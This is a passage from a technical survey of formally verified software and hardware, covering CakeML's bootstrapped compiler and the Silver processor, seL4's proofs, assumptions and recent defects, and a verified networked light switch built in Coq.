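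The translator also adds the condition that q is non-empty. The definition has no equation for `best []`, so the CakeML code would raise an exception on an empty list. As *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (2017) explains, the translator generates preconditions that exclude such run-time exceptions, including division by zero. Whoever calls `best` must then prove that the agent always has at least one possible action.

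The remaining proof is the induction from the first section, which is about a mathematical function, with no memory and no overflow. CakeML's integers can't overflow, so `i+1` needs no overflow proof either. (The later discussion of numerical code covers CakeML's treatment of floating-point action values.) The call to `act` is harder because it has side effects, which mathematical functions don't. To handle input and output, the developers extended the translator and also adapted a program logic for verifying hand-written CakeML code.

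### Compiling the compiler

To get from CakeML code to machine code, a user could run the compiler as an ordinary program. The developers instead have HOL4 evaluate it in the logic. HOL4 can work out the result of a function by rewriting with its defining equations, and each rewrite is a step that the kernel checks:

best [2,5,5] = scan [5,5] 1 0 2 = scan [5] 2 1 5 = scan [] 3 1 5 = 1.

The outcome is a theorem, best [2,5,5] = 1. Since `compile` is also a function in the logic, HOL4 can apply the same method to it and prove

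compile(best_prog) = Success(best_code),

where best_prog is the CakeML program and best_code is a specific list of bytes. This theorem, the translator's theorem and the compiler's theorem combine into one about best_code that does not mention the compiler at all.

Nothing in this procedure depends on the program being `best`. Putting `compile` in its place gives bootstrapping in the logic:

1. The developers prove `compile` correct for all source programs.
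2. The translator turns `compile` into a CakeML program, compile_prog, with a theorem that compile_prog computes `compile`.
3. HOL4 evaluates `compile` on this program and proves that compile(compile_prog) = Success(compile_code).

By the theorem from step 1, the bytes in compile_code behave like compile_prog, which computes `compile` by step 2, so the machine code implements the compiler. In step 3, HOL4 derives an equation, just as it did for the list 2, 5, 5. The argument is not circular because it never relies on an unproved version of the compiler.

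Kumar's thesis describes the first version, which compiled most of the compiler to bytecode, an intermediate code for a simple abstract machine. A hand-verified program then converted the bytecode to x86-64. Tan and colleagues extended the method to the whole compiler and to the final bytes. On their computer, the translator took about 9 hours and the evaluation 24 to 30. Running the register allocator by rewriting was infeasible, so they ran it outside HOL4 and had a proved checker examine the result, much as CompCert does. Because the checker is proved, the final theorem has no extra assumptions.

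### Which trust this removes, and which remains

With extraction, a user has to trust the extractor, the compiler for the language it prints, and that language's run-time system, including the garbage collector. Bootstrapping in the logic removes all of these from the trusted computing base. The only step left is to copy the bytes from the theorem into a file. When the specification is a function in the logic, CakeML's own semantics no longer has to be trusted either, because it is only an intermediate step in the proof, like the C semantics in seL4.

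The trusted base still includes the model of the processor's instructions, among other things. Most of the assumption installed(C, m) also remains unproved. A short piece of assembly code sets up memory before the program starts, ordinary tools link it to the compiled bytes, and the operating system loads the result and performs input and output. Tan and colleagues have not formalised linking, so they do not extend the theorem to programs that the bootstrapped compiler produces when run. The theorem about `compile_code` ensures that this code prints the same output as `compile` would. An agent's developers could get a theorem about their own program's machine code by evaluating the compiler on the program in HOL4, as with `best`.

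CakeML also requires trust in HOL4. Kumar discusses an attack from Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, in which someone plants code in a compiler's executable that reinserts itself whenever the compiler compiles its own source, so that reading the source reveals nothing. This attack does not work directly on CakeML, because no earlier executable compiles the compiler. The attacker would have to tamper with HOL4 so that it recognised the CakeML compiler. Kumar replies that people can export the proofs and check them with a different program, but he concedes that these proofs are too large to export easily.

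*Metamath Zero* (2019) raises a related objection, that the bootstrap is incomplete. HOL4 is written in ML, but CakeML does not support enough of ML to compile it. According to CakeML's repository, the developers build HOL4 with Poly/ML, an unverified ML compiler. Even compiling HOL4 with CakeML would not rule out errors because, as Kumar notes, a faulty prover might wrongly verify itself.

### The backend and the garbage collector

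The backend does everything after parsing and type checking. Tan and colleagues count 12 intermediate languages in it, while Myreen counts eight in 2021. The backend originally produced code for five commercial processor architectures: x86-64, two generations of ARM, MIPS and RISC-V.

The function `scan` shows why a compiler for a functional language needs more stages than one for C. In ML a function takes one argument at a time, so `scan xs` is a function that takes `i`, and a naive compiler would build a new closure (a function value together with the variables it needs) for each argument. An early stage merges the four applications into a single call with four arguments. The optimisations in this stage improved speed the most of those Tan and colleagues tested. Later stages remove closures and turn the code into an imperative program.

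Tan and colleagues describe the stage that turns structured values into machine words as one of the most delicate. It turns an abstract list such as 2, 5, 5 into words in memory linked by pointers, and the garbage collector then has to tell the pointers from the numbers. To make this possible, CakeML sets the lowest bit of each word to 1 for a pointer to data and 0 for a small integer or the address of a piece of code.

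The collector copies the data the program can still reach into fresh memory and updates the pointers to it, so its proof has to show that the program computes the same results as if nothing had moved. Because the collector reads and changes the whole stack, it also complicates the proof of register allocation. The collector and its proof cover only programs that run on one processor at a time. The theorem gives no upper limit on how long a collection takes, which would matter for a controller that has to react quickly.

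CakeML's proofs use a clock to show that compilation preserves non-termination, whereas CompCert's use a decreasing measure. CakeML's semantics is an interpreter written as a function in the logic, and such a function must return a result for every input. The interpreter therefore takes a number, the clock, as fuel and times out when the fuel runs out. A program runs forever if it times out for every starting value of the clock. For each pass, the developers prove that if the original program gives some result with clock c, including a timeout, the new program gives the corresponding result with clock c + k for some finite k. So if the original times out for every c, the new program times out for arbitrarily large clocks and also runs forever.

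Myreen says the generated code runs at speeds in the same range as code from other ML compilers. Tan and colleagues found that it performed less well on programs that rely on arrays, partly because the compiler never removes bounds checks on array accesses. This would slow the matrix operations of a neural network.

### Silver: a verified processor below the compiler

Most of what remains of installed(C, m) on an ordinary computer concerns the operating system and the processor, and nobody has proved that they behave as CakeML assumes. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019), Lööw, Kumar and colleagues removed much of this assumption by building Silver, a processor simple enough to verify. Silver is 32-bit and executes instructions one at a time, without the overlapping that makes commercial processors fast. They ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure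 after manufacture.

The developers defined Silver's instruction set as a function, Next, which maps a machine state to the state after one instruction. They described the circuit in HOL4 and proved that it carries out Next. A generator modelled on CakeML's translator turned the circuit into Verilog, a standard language for describing hardware, and produced a proof that the Verilog behaves like the circuit. The processor's theorem is that for every k, there is some number of clock cycles after which the Verilog design reaches the state that Next reaches in k steps. The developers also wrote the system calls for input and output in Silver's machine code and verified them.

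Their main example is a program that counts words. The final theorem assumes that

- the input is no larger than about 5 MB,
- memory initially holds the compiled program, the system calls and the input, and
- the memory chip and the devices that handle output behave as modelled.

Then the Verilog processor eventually halts and stays halted, and its output is an initial part of the output the specification requires. If it halts with exit code 0, the output is complete. The theorem about the hardware therefore still allows for running out of memory. One theorem connects a mathematical definition of word counting to a circuit description, and a program that reads action values and prints the result of `best` could have a theorem of the same form. Earlier projects had also combined verified compilers with verified processors, but Lööw and colleagues report that none could run its own compiler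 on its own processor with a proof. CakeML's compiler runs on Silver, with a theorem like the word counter's.

Proving the assumptions also exposed errors. Some of the pointer-alignment conditions in installed(C, m) contradicted each other, so no machine state could satisfy them, and the compiler's top theorem was true but, strictly read, applied to no machine. The error was easy to correct, but nobody had noticed it until someone tried to prove that the condition held. The out-of-memory allowance had also hidden failures unrelated to memory use. The compiled program checked its environment when it started, and if a check failed it stopped with an out-of-memory error, which the theorem permits. The first programs that Lööw and colleagues ran on Silver stopped in this way because the memory layout was slightly wrong. Lööw and colleagues replaced these checks with ones that can't stop the program.

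Below the Verilog, users must still trust that the formal semantics of Verilog agrees with the commercial tool that turns Verilog into a configuration for the chip, and that this tool has no bugs. They must also trust the printing of the Verilog text, the chip, the memory, some unproved Verilog that connects Silver to the board, and a Python script on a neighbouring ARM processor that loads memory and handles output. Lööw and colleagues think a little more work could remove the need to trust several of these, including the script. Myreen reports that Lööw later verified a compiler that does part of the hardware tool's work, translating a subset of Verilog into netlists, which list the chip's components and their connections.

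Silver is a demonstration and far too slow for most uses. A one-line program that CakeML compiles in two or three seconds on an Intel processor takes about four hours to compile on Silver.

### Verified applications

The compiler is the largest verified CakeML program, but the developers and their collaborators have also verified Unix-style tools such as `grep`, `sort` and `diff`. Like the word counter, each has a theorem relating its output to a mathematical specification. They have also verified a program that checks vote counts and a monitor for cyber-physical systems, which are machines under software control. Other CakeML programs run on seL4, where they filter messages or attest to the state of older embedded systems.

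Many of CakeML's applications are certificate checkers. One, for example, checks proofs produced by unverified solvers for logical formulas. *Dandelion* (2022) checks approximations of mathematical functions. A single multiplication in this check could take up to 6 hours inside HOL4, so *Dandelion* compiles that part to machine code with CakeML. The binary reads its input with an unverified parser, which still has to be trusted.

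Candle is a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. Kumar laid the groundwork in his thesis by proving, under an assumption about set theory, that HOL Light's inference rules yield only true statements. He also verified a CakeML implementation of HOL Light's kernel.

CakeML also accepts programs from outside HOL4. *A Verified Compiler from Isabelle/HOL to CakeML* (Hupel and Nipkow, 2018) describes a translation of Isabelle/HOL functions into CakeML that combines a small proof-producing step with a verified compiler. This gives Isabelle users, including those who verify planners, a route to machine code.

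### Effort

The CakeML developers do not appear to have published their total effort in person-years. Lecture slides by Myreen (2019) date the initial effort to 2012–2014 and name four people, each responsible for one or two parts. Four people working on nothing else for three full years would make 12 person-years. The first version probably took well under that, since Kumar was a doctoral student who also worked on the theorem prover, and the project had no funding of its own at first.

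In 2015 Kumar counted about 100,000 lines of definitions, proofs and proof automation in CakeML, excluding HOL4's libraries. Tan and colleagues give the same round figure for the redesigned compiler in 2019. At the rates implied by CompCert's figures, 100,000 lines would take roughly six to eight person-years, but the two teams used different proof assistants and may count lines differently. The total including later work must be larger. CakeML's website lists about 50 contributors besides the main developers, many of whom worked on a single part.

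The effort is better documented for some individual parts. Myreen records that Armaël Guéneau adapted the program logic for hand-written code to CakeML, and proved it sound for the whole language, during a five-month internship. For Silver, Lööw and colleagues say only that connecting the system calls to CakeML took much more work than they expected.

### The state of the project

The compiler now produces code for six processor designs, including Silver. CakeML's *Projects*, an undated overview on the project's website, lists verified checkers, the compiler backend and two further compilers as the most active parts, and bootstrapping and Candle as less active. It lists the floating-point work as idle, along with Silver, which takes the chain into hardware, and the space cost semantics, which rules out memory exhaustion.

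PureCake, one of the two newer compilers, translates a language similar to Haskell into CakeML. The other compiles Pancake, a low-level language first intended for device drivers, the programs that control hardware such as network cards. Pancake programmers manage memory themselves and can keep its use small. The language is also meant to make it easy to verify source programs and simple to extend the results to machine code. Its compiler uses only the lower stages of CakeML's backend.

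CakeML's overview also lists a route from Dafny, a language whose tools prove many properties of programs automatically, as a project that has barely begun. That entry may be out of date, since *Baking for Dafny* (2025), funded by an Amazon Research Award, already describes a version of the Dafny compiler that generates CakeML.

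## seL4: a kernel proved from abstract specification to binary

CompCert and CakeML extend a proof about one program down to machine code, but that program usually shares a processor and memory with others. If a faulty logging tool could overwrite the list of action values while `best` reads it, the theorem about `best` would no longer describe what the machine does. The operating-system kernel is responsible for keeping programs apart. It runs in the processor's privileged mode, where no hardware protection limits the damage from a mistake. seL4 is a kernel with proofs that connect an abstract specification to its C code and, on two processor families, to the binary.

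### What a microkernel does

Most kernels contain file systems, network code and device drivers. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's designers, estimates in his overview, *seL4*, that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and counts about ten critical exploits a year for Linux. A microkernel includes only the functions that must run in privileged mode. seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code and provides threads, address spaces (the separate view of memory that each program gets), message passing and delivery of hardware interrupts. Drivers and file systems run as ordinary programs, each confined to its own memory.

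Access depends on capabilities, which are tokens that each identify an object and give the holder certain rights over it. They are stored in memory that only the kernel can write. Klein and colleagues count six system calls, five of which require a capability; the sixth only gives up the processor. Suppose an agent's planner has run `best` and calls `act` to drive the motor. On seL4 this call becomes a message to the motor driver. The planner can send it only if it holds a capability for the endpoint, the kernel object through which the driver receives messages. A logging tool without that capability can't move the motor, even if it malfunctions badly.

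### One check in four descriptions

The kernel also controls which programs can use which memory, and one small check in this code shows how the layers of the proof fit together. After seL4 starts, it gives the first user program capabilities for all free memory, called untyped memory. To use some of it, a program invokes the Retype operation, which turns part of an untyped region into an object of a given type.

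Suppose the agent's memory manager holds a capability u for an untyped region. It retypes part of the region into a frame (memory that ordinary programs can read and write), gets a capability f for the frame, and gives the planner a derived capability f′. The planner stores its action values in the frame. Later the manager needs the same memory for a thread control block, where the kernel records a thread's state. If the planner still held f′, it could overwrite the kernel's records. So before the kernel reuses the region from the start, it must check that no capability derived from u still exists. If one does, the kernel allocates only from the unused part of the region.

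The abstract specification records a tree, in which parent(c) is the capability that c derives from. In simplified form, the check is

hasChildren(u) = there is a capability c with parent(c) = u.

This is clearly the right question, but to answer it literally, a kernel would have to search every capability in the system.

The next description is the executable specification, which fixes data structures and algorithms. The team wrote it first as a prototype in Haskell, a functional language that operating-system developers could learn and that a tool could translate into Isabelle/HOL. They connected the prototype to a hardware simulator and ran real user programs on it, so they could test the design before anyone had written the final kernel. Here the tree has become a doubly linked list in which the descendants of a capability come directly after it:

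```
hasChildren u = next u /= null && isParentOf u (next u)
```

The function `isParentOf` mainly compares memory regions. To check whether u has descendants, the kernel applies it only to u and the next entry in the list. If the list contains u, f, f′ and an unrelated region v, in that order, the next entry is f, whose memory lies inside u's region, so the function returns true. After the manager revokes u's descendants and the kernel deletes f and f′, the next entry is v, whose memory lies elsewhere, so the function returns false.

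The developers translated the Haskell into C by hand. Haskell needs a run-time system much larger than the kernel, with a garbage collector that does not suit real-time systems, and automatic translation would have lost most chances to make the C fast. The C version of the check looks roughly like this:

```
int hasChildren(slot_t *u) {
  slot_t *n = (slot_t *)(u->links & ~7u);
  return n != 0 && isParentOf(u, n);
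}
```

Each entry starts at an address whose last few bits are zero. The kernel saves memory by storing flags in those bits, so the code must clear them before using the address. In the binary, the function consists of a load, an instruction or two that clears the bits, a comparison and a branch.

Two refinement proofs connect the first three descriptions. The relation between the abstract and executable states requires, among other things, that the list contain the same capabilities as the tree, with each capability's descendants directly behind it. If the states are related, the two versions of `hasChildren` give the same answer. The relation between the executable specification and the C code links the list to bytes in memory, and the proof must show that whenever `n` is not zero, it points to a real entry. Because the chain runs from the abstract specification to the C code, errors in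 the Haskell prototype or in the translation by hand would make a proof fail rather than invalidate the theorem.

### Invariants

The quick check gives the right answer only if the list is always in order. If a capability for part of u's region sat further down the list, behind an unrelated entry, the check would miss it. The order of the list is therefore an invariant, a property that must be true before and after every kernel operation. In *seL4*, a shorter account from 2010, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report proving about 80 such invariants of the executable specification. Some are simple. Every object starts at a multiple of its own size, and no two objects overlap. The thread that runs when there is nothing to do is always in the idle state, so the kernel can skip certain tests for it.

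The invariants behind memory reuse are much stronger. If an object anywhere in memory is live, meaning that other objects may refer to it, the derivation list must contain a capability that covers it, in the right position. The object and that capability must also hold enough information to find everything that refers to the object. The kernel can then check a property of the whole system by comparing two neighbouring entries in the list.

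Invariants take a lot of work to prove because every part of the kernel has to preserve them. For example, the kernel keeps ready-to-run threads in queues stored as linked lists. The team had to prove that the functions that add and remove threads keep the links correct, and also that no other memory write in the kernel damages a queue. Most such proofs would be trivial in a large program with separate modules, but a microkernel's few functions depend heavily on one another.

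According to Klein and colleagues, the step from the abstract to the executable specification took almost 8 of the 11 person-years spent on kernel-specific proof, and the step to C took less than 3. About 80% of the work on the first step went into invariants and the rest into matching the two specifications, so the invariants took over 6 person-years, more than half of the total. The C proof took less work partly because it could reuse them.

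The team also designed the kernel to need fewer and simpler invariants. It runs with interrupts disabled, apart from a few chosen points in long operations such as deleting objects, so the proof never has to cover two kernel operations at once. At one of those points, the kernel returns to the user program, deals with the interrupt and restarts the operation from the beginning. Programs outside the kernel decide how to divide up memory, so the proof only has to show that the kernel's mechanism for dividing it works. The verification covers a single processor core.

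### Checking the binary against the C code

The refinement proofs end at the C code, which the developers compile with GCC. GCC has no correctness proof, so they use translation validation to check each compiled kernel against the C code.

To check the binary against the C code, a tool in Isabelle/HOL exports each C function as a graph of simple operations, with exactly the meaning that the refinement proof gave it. In HOL4, another tool uses a formal model of the Arm instruction set from the University of Cambridge to work out what each function in the binary does, and turns the result into a graph too. A third program pairs the two graphs for each function and breaks the claim that the binary refines the C code into many small claims. It passes these to SMT solvers, which are automatic tools that decide whether a logical formula about things like 32-bit words and memory contents can ever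 be true.

For `hasChildren`, the C code computes `w & ~7u` from a word w. A compiler might instead shift w right by three bits and left again. The tool can ask the solver for a 32-bit word w with

(w & ~7) ≠ ((w >> 3) << 3).

The solver shows that the two computations agree for all 2³² values. Loops take more work because a formula has to be finite. The tool must find matching points in the two loops and a relation between their variables, then have the solver confirm that each iteration preserves the relation. This is a simulation proof in which a program, rather than a person, chooses the relation.

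The assurance at this level is somewhat weaker. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't strictly one end-to-end theorem in Isabelle/HOL, because it depends on outside solvers, although its statement composes logically with the others. The seL4 Foundation, which coordinates the kernel's development, names the solvers as Z3 and SONOLAR in *What the Proofs Assume* and concedes that they offer less assurance than Isabelle/HOL and HOL4. The check also works only on some processors and with certain compiler settings, but it removes the compiler and linker from the trusted computing base.

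### Why not compile the kernel with CompCert?

Compiling seL4 with CompCert was a possible alternative to checking binaries, since CompCert already had a proof when the team began that work. One obstacle is that CompCert's theorem is in Coq and the kernel's theorems are in Isabelle/HOL. A proof in one system can't use a theorem from the other, so somebody would have to assume that both definitions of C agree.

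CompCert's C semantics and the one used in the seL4 proof disagree about `hasChildren`. CompCert treats a pointer as a block with an offset, so clearing its low bits has no usable result. Under that semantics, the kernel goes wrong as soon as it uses `n`, and CompCert's theorem no longer applies. The seL4 proof treats memory as one long array of bytes with machine words as addresses, so clearing the bits is ordinary arithmetic. Retype also relies on this model, because the same bytes hold a program's data at one time and a thread control block at another.

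The seL4 proof is stricter than CompCert about signed integer overflow, which CompCert permits but the proof treats as an error that must never occur. This difference is harmless, since code that never overflows behaves the same under either definition.

Heiser argues more generally that C is ambiguous, so a compiler may not give a program the meaning that a proof assumes. Translation validation avoids this problem by checking the compiled binary directly against the C semantics used in the kernel proof. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, notes on its website that other teams have verified optimising C compilers, but calls combining such results in a single framework a significant scientific challenge.

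### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel that follows its specification could still let one program damage another if the specification allowed it, so the team also proved security properties of the specification.

For integrity, a policy P lists what each component may do to each of the others, such as writing to its memory or sending it messages. A kernel state fits P if its capabilities give no component more access than P allows. The theorem, simplified, is:

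if a state s fits P, and a system call by component X takes the kernel from s to s′, then s′ fits P, and everything that differs between s and s′ is something P allows X to change.

Because s′ also fits P, the theorem applies to the next call and, by induction, to any number of calls. If P gives the logging tool no way to write to the planner's frame, then no sequence of calls by the tool can change the action values there. A component also can't acquire rights beyond those in the policy. Integrity concerns one run of the kernel at a time, so refinement carries it from the abstract specification to the C code, and to the binary where that proof exists.

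Availability means that one component can't interfere with another's access to resources. For memory, this follows largely from the kernel's design. The kernel never allocates memory for itself, so a program that wants a new kernel object must supply the memory from its own share, and a runaway program can exhaust only the memory it holds.

Confidentiality needs a comparison of two runs. Write s ≈ₐ t if states s and t look the same to component A. In outline, the theorem requires that the two runs be at the same point in the schedule, with the same component X running. Then

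if s ≈ₐ t, and s ≈ₓ t whenever P lets X send information to A, then after the next step s′ ≈ₐ t′.

If two states differ only in a password held by component X, and the policy does not permit X to inform A, then A sees the same thing in both runs whatever X does, and can learn nothing about the password. The policy can also require information to take a particular route, for example by letting a camera driver inform the planner and the planner inform the motor driver, with no direct path from camera to motor. The paper *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement* calls the property a variant of intransitive noninterference, "intransitive" because permission for each of two steps does not imply permission for the direct path. Refinement carries the property to the C code only because the developers had first removed the choices left open in the abstract specification.

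This theorem comes with stricter conditions than integrity. Slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where the team then worked, list three:

- Devices may not access memory directly.
- The kernel delivers no device interrupts to the partitions.
- No one may reconfigure the channels between partitions.

A sensor driver in such a system has to keep asking its device for new data, because the device can't interrupt it.

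The confidentiality theorem applies between scheduling domains, which are groups of threads that run in fixed time slots, but not between arbitrary threads. Until 2026, developers had to compile a single, permanent schedule into the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, has since implemented and verified a way to load schedules at run time, so virtual machines can have long slots while they start up and short ones afterwards.

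The theorem does not cover timing. A program may be able to infer what another program did from how quickly its own memory reads complete, because both leave traces in the processor's cache. Researchers at UNSW Sydney are working on a kernel that closes these timing channels and on proofs about its C code.

### What holds on which processor

Each proof applies to particular configurations of the kernel, and many configurations have only some of the theorems. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements. A dash means the developers have announced no completed proof. The last column shows whether programs in the verified configuration can use the processor's floating-point hardware.

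| Configuration | C code refines specification | Binary refines C code | Integrity | Confidentiality | Floating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 32-bit (i.MX 6) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Arm 32-bit with virtual machines | yes | – | – | – | no |
| Arm 64-bit with virtual machines | yes (2024) | – | yes (2025) | yes (August 2026) | yes |
| RISC-V 64-bit | yes | yes (2021) | yes (2021) | yes (2021) | no |
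| x86 64-bit | yes | – | – | – | yes |
| Arm 32-bit, mixed-criticality | design only | – | – | – | no |
| RISC-V 64-bit, mixed-criticality | yes (June 2026) | – | – | – | no |

The 2021 dates for RISC-V come from Heiser's *The seL4 Report* (2022). The x86 proof excludes the fast path, a hand-optimised route through the kernel for common messages, and the proof of the fast path on RISC-V is still in progress.

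The last column matters for an agent that stores its action values as floating-point numbers. Only the 64-bit Arm configuration has both hardware floating point and the two security theorems, but its developers still have to trust the compiler.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), extending the security proofs to 64-bit Arm required new proof techniques because the earlier security proofs had not covered virtual processors or floating-point state. The kernel loads this state into physical registers, where it may remain after the kernel switches to another thread. A confidentiality proof has to show that the next thread cannot obtain any information from it.

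The mixed-criticality version of the kernel lets safety-critical and less important tasks share a processor. In Heiser's example, a control loop runs every 100 milliseconds and needs 20 milliseconds each time. A network driver must be able to interrupt the loop, or the system would lose data, but a faulty driver must not take the loop's processor time. The kernel can limit the driver to, for example, 2 of every 10 microseconds. This version changed much of the kernel's code and interface. The team finished the design-level proof in January 2022, and Proofcraft announced the C proof for RISC-V on 29 June 2026. Proofcraft is now porting the proof to 64-bit Arm.

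Time limits help only if the kernel itself is quick enough. The team computed a guaranteed upper bound on the running time of every system call on an older Arm processor. That result went out of date when Arm stopped publishing instruction timings. Heiser reports that his group has recently repeated the analysis for open-source RISC-V processors.

### What the proof cost, and what changes cost

The published totals for the first proof are 11, about 20 and about 25 person-years. The figure of 11 covers only the work specific to seL4. Heiser still gives it in 2026 and notes that it excludes reusable frameworks.

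In 2010 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, and Klein and colleagues say that the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. The other 1,200 match the size that the seL4 Foundation gives for the code that starts the kernel, which the proof leaves out. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C. The functional correctness proof was completed on 29 July 2009. The proofs and specifications grew to 480,000 lines by 2014 and now total well over a million.

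The effort needed to verify a change depends less on its size than on how many invariants it affects. Klein and colleagues give three examples. A new system call that combined a short sequence of existing ones took a day to write and less than a person-week to verify. Adding interrupts and Arm's address translation, a large extension, took 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof. Giving programs a one-time capability to reply to a message affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, because it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on.

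The developers have published dates for ports more often than figures for effort. On RISC-V, the proofs of the binary, integrity and confidentiality appeared between May and December 2021. On 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft took 28 months to get from functional correctness to confidentiality. These intervals can't be converted to person-years, because nobody has said how many people worked on each port or how continuously.

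Moving to a new circuit board with the same type of processor should take much less work, and the developers are trying to automate it. The seL4 Foundation's presentation *seL4 verification* counted 18 of 32 configurations as verified, and by March 2026 its later *Development Roadmap* listed proof support for all Arm boards. The roadmap sets the third quarter of 2028 as the target for a proof covering multicore systems in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel.

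Heiser argues that the original effort was no greater than for conventionally developed high-assurance code, but that only a component with as many uses as a kernel could justify it. Almost all these figures are for proofs that people wrote by hand, before AI systems began to prove seL4 theorems.

### What the proofs assume

The Foundation's list of assumptions is specific enough to show where a fault could still occur:

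- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware, have no proof.
- **Boot code.** The theorems begin once the kernel is in memory in a consistent initial state.
- **Caches and address translation.** The proof assumes that the code managing them is correct and that these operations have no effect on the kernel's behaviour.
- **Hardware.** The processor must work as the formal model predicts. Physical damage, overheating or stray radiation can break this assumption.
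- **Direct memory access.** Many devices read and write memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that they are absent or never misbehave.

The assumption about direct memory access is awkward for an agent that runs its neural network on a graphics processor, because graphics processors normally use direct memory access. Some hardware can restrict which memory a device can reach, but none of the verified configurations takes it into account. For the kernel's theorems to hold for the whole system, the graphics processor's driver needs its own proof.

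The proof also assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, even though the kernel's own instructions go through the processor's address translation. The team identified the conditions for this by hand and proved that the kernel meets them, but Isabelle can't check that they found every condition.

### Where defects have appeared

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009, despite constant testing and more than a decade of use. It also reports small defects in every class of code and assumption that the proofs leave out. This is the developers' own account, but their detailed release notes support it.

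The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (22 July 2026) describes two defects that affected verified Arm configurations. One could crash the whole system. On 32-bit Arm, a program can map a frame into its address space through a page table (the structure the processor uses to translate addresses) and then remove the page table. The capability for the frame still records the old address. If the program then called the kernel to clean the cache at that address, the kernel tried to access it without checking whether anything was still mapped there. The access failed inside the kernel, and the kernel stopped.

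The flaw was in every earlier version of seL4, including the proved ones. In the formal model, a cache operation changes nothing and so can't fail. Klein and colleagues had written in 2010 that the kernel would never allow anything to crash it, but added that this depended on the assumptions and that an attacker should look there. Only a program with the rights to map frames and to map and unmap page tables could trigger the crash. Microkit and CAmkES, two common frameworks for building systems on seL4, don't give their components those rights.

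The other defect could corrupt PAR_EL1, a register that holds the result of an address translation requested by a guest operating system when an Arm processor runs virtual machines. The kernel didn't save and restore this register correctly when it switched threads. With the right timing, one guest could overwrite another's result before the other guest read it. The Foundation rates the severity as medium. Ordinary programs outside the guest's kernel were not at risk. The proof assumes that the kernel saves and restores registers correctly, so this defect also left every theorem valid but made its conclusion false on real hardware.

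The release also fixed a more serious defect in an unverified x86 configuration, where a malicious virtual machine and its monitoring program could together run their own code with the kernel's privileges. People verifying the mixed-criticality version had found some of the other faults that the release fixed.

Version 17.0.0 followed soon afterwards. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* describes it as the result of fixing unverified configurations and auditing the code that the proofs don't cover in verified configurations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reported several of the problems. Like its predecessor, the release contains security fixes, and the Foundation recommends upgrading.

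## A networked light switch proved from packets to processor

CompCert and CakeML have theorems about whatever program someone compiles, and seL4 has theorems about a kernel that waits for other software to call it. None of these theorems specifies how a complete device should respond to its surroundings. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem that does this for a small device that takes commands from a network and switches a light on or off.

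The device runs on a RISC-V processor on an FPGA, wired to an Ethernet card and to a relay that switches the bulb. The proof covers the application, device drivers, compiler and processor, all inside Coq. Erbsen and colleagues call it the first verification of a realistic embedded system, because earlier projects had limited the program's interaction with the outside world, invented simpler instruction sets or used unrealistic input and output. CakeML's processor Silver, for example, has its own instruction set, and its word counter starts with all its input already in memory.

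*The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a first version built from a commercial RISC-V microcontroller and C code compiled by GCC. The team then replaced the hardware and the software separately, and checked that each verified half worked with the conventional version of the other. This tested the formal model of RISC-V against a real chip and a real compiler, which no proof inside Coq could do.

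### A specification made of traces

Processors commonly control devices through memory-mapped input and output, in which certain addresses lead to devices instead of memory. A load from one such address may read a sensor, and a store to another may operate a switch. The formal model records each such load or store in a log, with its address and value. The log is a trace, like the ones in CompCert's theorem, and the specification is a set T of allowed traces. The device is correct if every trace it can produce belongs to T.

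Suppose, to simplify, that loading from address N returns the latest network command and storing to address L sets the relay. The value 1 means "on", 0 means "off", and anything else means that no valid command has arrived. T then contains the traces in which every load of 0 or 1 from N leads directly to a store of the same value to L, and L receives no other stores. This trace is allowed:

load(N, 1), store(L, 1), load(N, 7), load(N, 0), store(L, 0)

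The trace load(N, 7), store(L, 1) is not in T, because the light changes without a valid command. T must also contain unfinished traces such as load(N, 1) alone, since the device produces that trace before it sets the relay. On the real device, receiving a single packet takes many loads and stores, so the specification must also define which sequences of them count as receiving a packet.

T does not mention a program, a programming language or a processor. It also suits a device that never stops and so has no final result to check. *From C to Interaction Trees* (2018) had already specified a server this way. The server is written in C and exchanges messages with several clients over a network, and the proof relates its traces to a simpler specification in which it handles one client at a time. That proof starts from the C code, whereas the light switch's proof continues into the hardware.

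### From the program to the processor

The team wrote the software in bedrock2, a small C-like language. Its only data type is the machine word, so values are never negative. The simplified device would run this code over and over:

```
v = load(N);
if (v < 2) { store(L, v); }
```

The program logic works backwards from the condition that should hold after a command to the condition that must hold before it. Bourgeat, Clester and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes*, give the corresponding rule for device loads in their model of RISC-V. Simplified, a load from address a achieves condition Q if

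a is a device address, and for every 32-bit value v, Q holds of v and of the log extended with load(a, v).

The surroundings enter the proof through the words "for every". The program can't choose what it will read, so the proof has to cover all 2³² values. Let h be the log at the start of an iteration, with no command still waiting. For every v, the proof must show that

- if v < 2, then h followed by load(N, v), store(L, v) is in T, and
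- otherwise, h followed by load(N, v) is in T.

Both follow from the definition of T. Without the test, the proof would fail at values like 7, because the program would send them straight to the relay.

The compiler simplifies expressions, assigns variables to registers or, when those run out, to memory, chooses instructions and encodes them as bytes. According to mit-plv's *bedrock2*, the MIT group's documentation for its code, the compiler's theorem is that if every execution of the source program satisfies a condition P, so does every execution of the compiled code. Since P can be any condition, the theorem also rules out the faulty compiler in Leroy's prime-number example.

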